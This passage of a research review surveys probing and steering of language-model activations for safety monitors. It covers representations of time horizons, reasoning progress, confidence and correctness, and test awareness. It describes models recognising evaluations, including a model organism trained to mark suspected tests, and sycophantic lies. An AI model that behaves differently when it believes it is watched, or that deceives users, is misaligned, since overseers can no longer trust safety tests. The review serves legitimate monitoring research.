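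8. Find the token and layer where the model makes the decision, and copy the relevant part of the activation from one prompt to another. Then check whether the effect depends on the order and spacing of the values or only on which value it was. Without this step, a researcher could mistake a set of labels for a scale.

Tests 1 to 4 need only labelled texts and saved activations, so a developer can run them before deciding what kind of probe to train.

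## How models represent time, deadlines and progress

A monitor might read at least four quantities related to time. Calendar time is the date or duration mentioned in a text. A decision's time horizon is when its outcome counts, such as a deadline. Temporal preference is how much less an agent values a reward because it comes later. Progress is how far a model has got through its own reasoning. A model could be halfway through its reasoning about a date in March while working to a five-year horizon and favouring quick results. The horizon and the preference matter most for safety. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long periods.

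### Dates and durations

Research has found that language models represent the years of the twentieth century along a curve. An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, 2023), used linear probes on Llama 2 models and suggested that calendar time lies along one direction. But a linear probe scores almost as well on a half circle as on a straight line.

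*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test. It averages the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, subtracts each average from the next, and checks whether the 34 resulting steps point in the same direction. If the averages lay along a half circle, each step would turn only about 5 degrees from the one before, but the first and last steps would point in nearly opposite directions.

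A representation of dates may also respond to things that aren't dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identifies a small linear subspace where swapping in the contents for another year changes the verb tense the model predicts. In early layers, the swap still worked more than 90% of the time when the new contents came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. A monitor that read this subspace might therefore mistake a four-digit order number for a year.

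Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several shapes directly. Their method, SMDS, starts from a hypothesis about the shape, which fixes how far apart any two values should be. If δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year, three of the hypotheses are

line: d = δ

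circle: d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

clusters: d = 0 for the same value, 1 otherwise

On the line, 15 January and 15 December are 92% of the maximum distance apart. On the circle, they are only 26% of it apart. SMDS looks for the linear projection of the activations, here into three dimensions, that best reproduces these distances. It then scores the projection on unseen examples:

stress = Σ(distance found − distance expected)² / Σ(distance expected)²

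Tiblias and colleagues chose the shape with the lowest stress. Their prompts described three people who did something at different times, for example "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Dates within a year formed a circle. Durations from a day to four years formed a line with roughly logarithmic spacing, as did frequencies from daily to once every six years. However, they accept that the logarithmic spacing of the labels may have produced this pattern.

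The shape also depended on the question. When the model had to name who came first, the activations at the last token of the prompt formed a circle. When it had to name the only person born in spring, they formed clusters, although the text before the question was the same. So one model can represent the same quantity as a curve at one token and as separate states at another, depending on what it has to do next.

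To test whether the models use these subspaces, the researchers added random noise to them at the date's token in the first layer. Noise in as few as two dimensions lowered accuracy, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the models use the subspaces, but not whether the circular shape matters, since noise would damage a line as much as a circle.

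A well-formed shape also doesn't guarantee a right answer. On the duration questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was right 62% of the time. The four smaller instruction-tuned models were right 9 to 32% of the time, while random guessing among the three names would give 33%. Several shapes often had similar stress, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold more than one valid shape for the same quantity.

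### Horizons from seconds to centuries

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied time horizons in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Each of their 4,588 prompts asked the head of a household to choose between two investments. Most prompts also set one of 16 horizons, from one second to five centuries, and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon.

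In plots of the first two or three principal components, the activations lay in order from seconds to centuries along a bent path. At the layers and tokens that mattered most, the first component explained 44 to 71% of the variance and the second 16 to 30%. The evidence is stronger for the order than for the bend, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not formally test the shape. They also warn that a flat plot of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort it. The activations formed a cluster for each horizon, but any representation would look clustered if the prompts contained only 16 values.

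The order might partly reflect the unit. Short horizons were given in seconds and hours and long ones in decades and centuries, so a model that represented only the unit word, such as "centuries", would produce some of the same order. Researchers could test this by checking whether "120 months" has the same position as "1 decade".

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) uses a cleaner design for measuring the bend. Its prompts are identical except for the phrase that gives the time horizon, which takes ten values from one day to 500 years. Averaging over scenarios then removes most of the variation unrelated to time. The study fits a curve through the ten averages and divides the curve's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio, called tortuosity, is 1 for a straight line and 1.57 for a half circle. Errors in the averages also lengthen the fitted curve, so a ratio slightly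 above 1 would be weak evidence of a bend.

In both designs, the prompt sets the time horizon. A monitor for scheming would need to detect the horizon the model adopts for itself, and a probe that reads horizons set by the prompt may not do that.

### From a graded horizon to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also traced information about the horizon to the point where the model answers. In Qwen's chat format, four tokens separate the user's message from the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant".

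At the first of these tokens, the activations were ordered by horizon, and those that led to the short-term option overlapped heavily with those that led to the long-term one. By the time the model reached the word "assistant", the activations for the two choices had formed separate groups. In the output of the attention layers, the separation grew over the tokens in between. Within each group, the activations were still ordered by horizon.

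To find which parts of the model drive the choice, the researchers copied the output of one component at a time from one prompt's run into another's, using 71 pairs of prompts. Replacing the attention output in layer 24 had the largest effect, removing about 56% of the difference in preference between the two prompts. Nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had a similar peak at 60 to 70% of their depth, which suggests where to look in a new model. But the peak effect was much smaller in the larger models, so a monitor would learn less from any single layer in them.

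The two choices were already separate in the first layer at the line break that follows "assistant". Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so the first layer can't contain a decision that layer 24 helps to make. The early separation must come from something in the prompt that predicts the choice, perhaps the horizon itself. A probe at this token could therefore predict the answer well without detecting a decision.

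The answers were also much cruder than the activations. In a separate test with 960 prompts, the model could have $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the first option pays in time. The table gives the share of answers that chose the ten-year option:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
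| 1 month | 42% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 missed the deadline about half the time because it almost always picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the two options, it chose the same investment in at most 6% of cases. A monitor that read a two-year horizon from the model's activations would correctly identify the horizon in the prompt, but that wouldn't be enough to predict the model's choice.

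Larger models did far better. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the option that paid in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models apply a simple cutoff at ten years instead of working out which option can pay. They point out that the smaller Claude models started to choose according to the order of the options at 20 and 50 years. But the larger sum also arrives at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same jump. Moving that payment to seven years would distinguish a fixed cutoff from correct reasoning.

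### Reading and steering preference

It isn't obvious that a model has a stable temporal preference to read. Economists often describe one with a discount rate k, where a reward A after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

On a standard questionnaire, people discount delayed money at a rate (k) of about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 to them now. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025 on the same questions, which makes the same $100 worth $80. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the exact sum at which the model switched from "now" to "later", its median k was 0.018, making it less patient than people by that measure.

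Probes nevertheless separate short-term from long-term answers very well. The researchers trained theirs on 300 pairs of answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", that contained no explicit time words. The best probe, at layer 26, classified 119 of 120 test answers correctly (99.2%). It also scored above 95% on answers that mentioned time. Probes at the first layer already reached about 80%, so part of the signal is in the wording. All the training answers were clearly short-term or clearly long-term, and nobody tested the probe on answers in between.

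For steering, the researchers took the direction of the layer-26 probe and added it at various layers. They measured the average log-probability of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term one. At layer 22 this score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength α:

| α | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

The total increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. The one-direction view predicts this steady rise, at least for how strongly the model leans towards one of two answers. The rise doesn't show that doubling the strength makes the model look twice as far ahead. At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues take as a possible sign that the straight path had left a curved surface. But any large enough push might make the text incoherent.

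Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 26, where the probe performed best, a steering strength of 20 raised the score by less than half as much as at layer 22. One likely reason is that changes at layer 22, unlike those at layer 26, still pass through the attention in layer 24. Activations also tend to have larger norms in later layers, so the same steering strength changes them proportionally less.

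Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers, and found the opposite order, with the best layer for steering after the best layer for reading. Their difference-of-means probe read best at layer 24 or 32, depending on the test set, while steering changed the model's choices most at layer 44. On a second task, about money, a repeat of the steering test with random sampling had its largest effect at layer 32. The best layer for steering therefore doesn't always come before the best layer for reading, and a developer has to test both on the task at hand.

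Their training answers were again either short-term or long-term. On new questions of the same kind, steering at layer 44 lowered the share of long-term choices from 77% to 34% in one direction and raised it to 93% in the other. A random vector of the same length moved the share by at most 5.6 percentage points at any layer.

The money task is a better test of a graded preference, because its answers aren't limited to two extremes. The model chose between a sum now and up to 100 times as much after delays from an hour to ten years. From its answers, Mráz and Shenk estimated how much it would need later to give up $100 now. Averaged over the delays, this was $267 without steering, $834 with strong steering towards the short term, and $112 with strong steering towards the long term. Weaker steering had smaller effects, so the trade-off changed gradually even though the steering direction came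 from two extremes. The strongest steering changes were large, but always less than 70% of the activation's usual length.

Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may not represent time alone, because the short-term and long-term training answers may also differ in abstraction and urgency. For example, one of their test questions asks about the first priority after a system failure. The short-term answer is to contain the damage, while the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture, which is also more abstract and less urgent. Their probe's accuracy fell from 96% on answers with explicit time words to 77% on answers like these. A monitor built on such a direction could flag a calm discussion of software design as long-term planning and miss a twenty-year plan written as a list of urgent tasks. Including both kinds of text in the training data would help separate time from abstraction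 and urgency.

### Progress through a chain of reasoning

Progress is easy to label after the fact. If a model has written k tokens of reasoning and has r tokens left, then

progress = k / (k + r)

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) divided this scale into ten equal bins and trained linear probes to predict which bin a token falls in. The training and test data came from three small models' reasoning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Both sets included all ten bins, so the middle of the scale was covered.

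The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, picked the right bin 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On average it was off by 1.1 bins, or about 11 percentage points. The probes were most certain near the beginning and the end of the reasoning. On reasoning longer than any in the training data (over 16,000 tokens), accuracy fell to 21.2% and the average error rose to two bins. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model, accuracy fell to about 13%, barely better than guessing.

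Some of the probe's error is unavoidable, because the length of the remaining reasoning may not yet be determined. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue the same partial reasoning eight times. In Qwen3-4B, the resulting progress values differed from their average by only 2.7 percentage points, so most of the probe's error has another cause.

A larger problem is that the probe may only be counting tokens. Dividing the number of tokens so far by the average reasoning length also gives an estimate of progress, without reading any activations. On new mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning of ordinary length from DeepScaleR, the best estimate of this kind was off by 18.5 points and the best probe was off by 15.7. The probe's advantage was much larger on long reasoning from Qwen3-4B, where it was off by 13.7 points and the length-based estimates were off by 37 or more. But that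 comparison covers only 40 examples, all chosen for being unusually long, and an estimate that assumes an average length is bound to fail on those.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to report their progress as they reason. The best version, based on Qwen3-4B, was off by 16 percentage points on average. The other two models were off by 28 points or more, which is worse than always answering 50%. That answer would be off by about 25 points on average if the reports are evenly spread.

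These results don't show what shape the representation of progress takes, because a probe with ten separate bins would work on a line, a curve or ten clusters. A monitor could use a rough reading of progress to tell that a model is about to finish, but not whether its reasoning is any good. A different probe may help with that. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that they could use the layers involved in temporal preference to detect whether earlier steps of a calculation contained an error, with 95% accuracy on errors they had inserted.

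### Which token to read

The evidence favours a different view for each quantity, and the best token to read differs too:

| Quantity | View the evidence favours | Intermediate values tested | Token to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date within a year | Curve, or clusters if the question asks for a category | Yes | Last token of the date |
| Duration | One direction with roughly logarithmic spacing | Yes | Last token of the duration |
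| Horizon in the prompt | Ordered, probably a curve | Yes, 16 values | Marker that ends the user's turn |
| Preference expressed in an answer | One direction, separating two extremes | Not by the probes | Last token of the answer |
| Choice the model is about to make | Two groups | No | The word "assistant" |
| Progress | Undecided | Yes, ten bins | Any token of the reasoning |

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of probe. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first read temporal preference at the last token of the prompt, a common default, which was the line break after "assistant". Their best probe there was about 93% accurate. Reading at the last word of the answer instead raised accuracy to 99.2% and made the steering vector more than ten times as long.

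A probe trained at one token may also fail at another. In plots for different parts of the prompt, short horizons were at the negative end of the first principal component in some and at the positive end in others. Some of these reversals may be artefacts, because PCA chooses the positive end arbitrarily and the researchers fitted it separately at each position. If the reversals are real, a monitor that applied one fixed direction to every token would sometimes read a deadline of seconds as one of centuries. Developers can check for this by testing the probe at every token where the monitor will use it.

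## How models represent confidence

"Confidence" can mean at least four things. Output probability is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is. An internal correctness signal is any pattern in the activations that predicts whether an answer is right. Uncertainty between values is uncertainty about one detail, such as whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday.

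A model's output probability, its stated confidence and a probe's reading of its activations can disagree. A model that has learned the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give "Sydney" a high output probability and state a confidence of 95%, while a probe on its activations classifies the answer as wrong. A model can also be sure that a flight leaves on Monday in half of all weeks and on Tuesday in the other half, and so give each day an output probability of about 50%. Developers can get output probability and stated confidence without looking at activations, so a probe is only worth building if it provides information that those two don't.

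### A correctness signal made of two averages

Cho and colleagues worked mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They fed the answers to 11 models, saved the activation at the last token, and trained a logistic probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On unseen questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

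Partial least squares, which picks the directions that vary most closely with the label, was used to test how many dimensions the signal needs. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions and then fell as the extra dimensions added noise. In GPT-2, the AUROC dropped from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. A single dimension came within 0.07 of the peak AUROC in every model.

Despite the title of their paper, *The Confidence Manifold*, they found no curve. Classifiers that can draw curved boundaries scored within 0.02 of the linear probe, and splitting each group into two or three clusters made the results slightly worse. A rule that compares an activation's distances to the two group averages did as well as a trained probe:

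confidence = σ(distance to incorrect average − distance to correct average)

The boundary between the groups, where the two distances are equal, is flat. The "manifold" is therefore a shift between two averages.

The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, but this number is not necessarily a calibrated probability. An activation that is one unit closer to the average for correct answers than to the average for incorrect ones scores 0.73. Doubling the length of every activation would raise the same answer's score to 0.88 without adding any evidence that it was correct.

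A bigger limitation is that every answer was labelled right or wrong, so the study doesn't test degrees of confidence. The answers also came from the dataset rather than the model, so the probe's output may not reflect how sure the model is of its own answers.

The researchers used three interventions to test whether the signal matters to the model:

- Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction moved its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Random directions moved it by less than one percentage point.
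- Erasing the direction reduced detection to chance. This doesn't reveal the number of dimensions, because erasing one direction is enough for any two-way label.
- Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of dimensions in which swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the predicted correctness. It worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models tested.

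Probes also outperformed output-based methods on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, compared with 0.44 to 0.64. On three sets of more ordinary questions, however, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and reading the probability of "True" scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the two-averages rule. The probe's advantage seems to be largest for mistakes the model makes confidently, which are also the hardest to catch by other means.

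### Degrees of accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as a graded label. They then trained a ridge probe to predict this label from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers.

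This is better evidence for a graded signal, because the labels include the middle of the scale. But the reading is far from exact, with a best R² of 0.55 on test questions. Noise in the labels explains little of the shortfall. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, random variation from drawing 50 answers would account for only about 4% of the variance in the labels.

A probe at the end of the prompt may mostly measure question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this with a baseline that includes difficulty. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to this baseline for comparing answers to different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A monitor that measures only difficulty could help a developer decide which questions need checking, but not which of two answers to the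 same question to trust.

Probes also predict correctness better once the model has answered. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on activations from before and after the answer in five open-weight models. The average AUROC rose from 0.70 before the answer to 0.76 after it on factual questions, from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic, and from 0.63 to 0.67 on mathematics. Kale then trained a ridge probe on the earlier activations to predict the later probe's output, which recovered about a third to two thirds of these gains. The ridge probe's targets were continuous, but they came from a probe trained on right-or-wrong labels, so the middle values aren't measured accuracies.

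### Linear probes against small neural networks

Kale also compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can fit curves. The measure was expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers rated at 90% are right 70% of the time, for example, the gap in that bin is 0.2. For probes that read activations after the answer, the errors were:

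| Probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Ridge regression | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Network with one layer | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Network with two layers | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The linear probes' advantage in the table is weak evidence for Kale's interpretation that confidence is already largely linear in the activations. Logistic and ridge regression both read a single direction, yet their errors differ by about 0.11, so much of that difference must come from how each method converts a position along its direction into a probability. The networks also had only 600 training examples, so they may have overfit badly. Logistic regression is still the sensible choice for a developer with a few hundred labels.

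### What the model says about its own confidence

Miao and Ungar separately asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to solve a problem, without solving it. A linear probe predicted these ratings with an R² of up to 0.85, so stated confidence was easier to read than accuracy. This probe's weights were almost at right angles to those of the accuracy probe, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it states.

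A low cosine similarity doesn't prove this, though. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, although activations hardly vary in most of them. They use a version that takes account of the covariance Σ of the activations:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

One way to compare two probes is to measure the correlation between their readings. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probe weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity of the weights is −0.8, which suggests the probes nearly oppose each other, but the correlation between their readings is 0.83. In experiments with truth probes, this correlation predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another (R² = 0.98) better than cosine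 similarity did (R² = 0.56).

Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces for accuracy and stated confidence, and found that the angles between them were about as large as those between random subspaces. But these angles also ignore how much activations vary in each direction. Correlating the two probes' readings on the same questions would be more informative.

The relation also depended on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the difference-of-averages directions for stated confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem,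 not from earlier reasoning.

Steering shows that the stated-confidence direction affects the ratings. The table gives the average rating, in percent, on a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18 | 23 | 29 |
| −0.50 | 29 | 51 | 36 |
| −0.25 | 37 | 57 | 49 |
| 0 | 45 | 65 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 65 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 71 | 89 | 84 |
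| 0.75 | 86 | 99 | 93 |

The rise is roughly linear, especially in Llama. But the steering vector came only from high and low ratings, and the averages could reflect a mixture of very low and very high ratings.

Miao and Ungar used this direction to correct the ratings. For each question, they used their accuracy probe to set a target rating, then chose the steering strength that should produce it. Calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The corrected ratings help users who see only the model's text. A monitor could skip the steering and report the probe's calibrated estimate directly.

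Other experiments suggest a less complete separation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes on activations at the last token before the answer predicted both stated confidence (R² of 0.39) and calibrated output probability (R² of 0.58). The two predictions were largely independent, which the paper interprets as two partial readouts of one richer internal state. The same activations predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Whether the model declined to answer depended on the confidence signals, and the activations held no further information about correctness that helped predict when it would decline.

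A monitor may need one probe to predict mistakes and another to predict when a model will withhold an answer. The second probe should probably read the token just after the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering at this token changed the model's later confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the first token of the answer had no effect. The model seems to store its confidence at the token after the answer and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

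### Truth directions differ between tasks

A correctness probe can fail on a new kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other datasets, the average AUROC was 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the models' activations did contain information about correctness on that dataset, but in a different direction.

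Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. The GPT-2 models barely improved. They were smaller and also were not instruction-tuned, so it is unclear from this study which difference mattered.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report more pessimistic results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes on seven datasets of factual, reading, biology and mathematics questions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer worked only between the more similar pairs, such as those trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better, so the failure doesn't seem to come from the probes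 being linear.

Two differences between the studies may explain their disagreement. Azizian and colleagues tested answers the models had written themselves, which is closer to how a monitor would work, while Cho and colleagues supplied the answers. They also compared their results with different baselines. An AUROC of 0.80 is much better than guessing but falls short of a probe trained for the task.

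Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile general and task-specific directions. A general direction exists, but training on one kind of example may not find it. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. These probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all five kinds and the lies together worked on all of them.

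The general direction was good for detecting truth, but steering the model with it slightly reduced performance. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers. Chat training also moved the model's representation of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe will work as well after further training.

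Even the instructions in the prompt affect how well probes transfer between tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one arithmetic task transferred weakly to factual questions when the prompt had no instructions, but scored 0.96 on them when the prompt asked the model to judge truth. The probes still failed to transfer to harder tasks.

### Reading the path through the layers

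All of these probes read an activation at one layer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, instead followed how the activation changes from layer to layer. They recorded what each MLP added at the last token of the prompt and described the resulting path with eleven measurements per layer. One of these, coherence, divides the distance covered by the length of the path:

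coherence = ‖m₁ + … + m_ℓ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

Here m_ℓ is the vector that the MLP in layer ℓ adds. If two MLPs add (3, 0) and (0, 4), the coherence is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the second adds (−2, 0) instead, it cancels most of the first vector, and coherence falls to 0.2.

A sparse linear probe combined these measurements with the output probability. The researchers tested it on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. They scored it by ranking answers from most to least confident, calculating the error rate among the top one, top two and so on, and averaging these rates. For four answers ranked right, right, wrong, right, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. Ranking the wrong answer last lowers the average to 0.06.

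The probe scored better than output probability in 41 of 45 comparisons. On a broad knowledge test, for example, it reduced the average error rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 0.51 to 0.29. Part of the gain may come from training, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, while output probability needs no labels. A larger probe that used the full activations at every layer did much better on one dataset, which asks about document summaries, so the eleven measurements miss some of the signal.

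Activations can take different paths through the layers even when the output probabilities are similar. In one pair of answers from Qwen2.5-14B, both with an output probability of about 0.97, the activation for the wrong answer had lined up with its final direction within the first third of the layers, while the activation for the right answer had not. This is only one pair, and the pattern differed on other tasks. Errors on the summaries came with unusually large changes near the final layers, and errors on a reading test came with sideways drift in the middle layers. In early tests, a probe often failed to beat output probability on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

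If two activations take different paths through the layers but end up in nearly the same place, no line or curve at the final layer can fully represent how likely each answer is to be right. But the study again labeled answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the path changes gradually with confidence.

### Uncertainty as a shorter vector

When a prompt is uncertain between two weekdays, the activation moves towards the centre of the weekday circle, as Gupta and colleagues found. Suppose u is the direction from the centre to a particular day and ρ is the distance from the centre:

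position = centre + ρ·u

The direction u shows which day it is, and the length ρ shows how certain the prompt is. For pairs of days two apart, the average length fell from 0.56 of the circle's radius when the prompt was fully certain to 0.43 when it was evenly split between the two days.

A linear probe can't read this kind of certainty across all seven days. Take a probe that points from the centre towards Monday, and suppose the days are evenly spaced. For Monday, its reading falls from 0.56 to 0.43 as certainty falls. For Thursday, which is almost opposite, it rises from −0.50 to −0.39. Averaged over the seven days, the reading is zero at any level of certainty. A monitor would have to measure the length itself:

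ρ = √(x² + y²)

where x and y are the coordinates relative to the centre. The accuracy direction that Miao and Ungar found is different, because a higher reading means a better chance of being right whatever the question is about.

The two patterns can be compatible because they describe different things. The main weekday prompts describe an irregular schedule, such as a flight that usually leaves on Monday, and the model could be completely sure of that schedule. The shorter vector is therefore evidence about uncertainty in the text, not about whether the model doubts its own answer. Gupta and colleagues only read these activations. To show that the model uses the vector's length, they would need to shorten the vector and check whether the model hedges more.

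Models can represent uncertainty about a value in ways other than vector length. In the number series that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the mean and the spread followed separate curves at right angles to each other. Wurgaft and colleagues found separate circles of weekdays stacked along a cylinder as the task got harder.

The uncertainty of the next token can also lie along one direction. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, measured it by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely:

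H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Agarwal and colleagues sampled prompts evenly from five bands of entropy, so they covered the middle of the scale. In the last layer's value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on, position along one main axis was strongly correlated with entropy. Removing this axis in Pythia-410M, a small open model, did not cause proportionate damage to the model's handling of uncertainty. They conclude that the axis reflects uncertainty but that the model does not have to use it to handle uncertainty. Entropy measures uncertainty in the output rather than correctness, so a confident misconception would score as certain.

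A monitor may also need to identify why the model is uncertain. *U-Space* (2026) compares prompts that are ambiguous, are incomplete or contain conflicting evidence. The directions for these three causes are similar but distinct, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65. Asking the user a question might resolve an ambiguous request, but a human may need to check the sources when evidence conflicts.

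### A line, a curve or two states

Linear probes can often read information about correctness from a model's activations, and in at least one model this information tracks degrees of accuracy. The evidence doesn't show that accuracy lies on a straight line, because a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with all three shapes. Without noise, the earlier half circle would give 0.99. Even a model with only two states, one for questions it gets right more than half the time and one for the rest, would give 0.87 if accuracy were spread evenly.

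Data like those of Miao and Ungar could distinguish these cases, because each question has a single activation at the end of the prompt, however many times the model answers it. The most useful questions are those the model gets right about half the time. If their activations form one group between those for low-accuracy and high-accuracy questions, confidence is graded. If they split between those two groups, the model has separate states. If confidence is graded, comparing the change in activations from low to middle accuracy with the change from middle to high would show whether the signal follows a curve. This comparison should use one type of question at a time, since changing the task can also change the direction, which would look like a curve.

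## How models represent being tested or watched

Researchers studying a model's confidence can check its answers against the facts, but they have no such check for whether it represents itself as being tested or watched. They know whether a prompt comes from a test, but not whether the model represents it as one. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this, because the question gives it a cue that the original prompt lacked.

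A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### Tests, observers and behaviour

Recognising a test is different from believing that someone is watching. A company may review conversations with real customers, and a program may score a test that no person reads. Neither belief necessarily changes what the model does.

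Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to signal when it recognises a test. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a property they want to study.) They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training made the model mention tests much less often in its reasoning, although it still remarked on test questions in up to 20% of cases on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, depending on what the system prompt stated:

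| Prompts | Nothing about testing | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" | "An evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 62.1% |

Telling the model that it was deployed had little effect on the knowledge questions, while telling it that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol. The two statements differ because a developer can test a deployed model. A probe trained to separate "evaluation" from "deployment" may therefore confuse whether the model is being tested with whether it is deployed.

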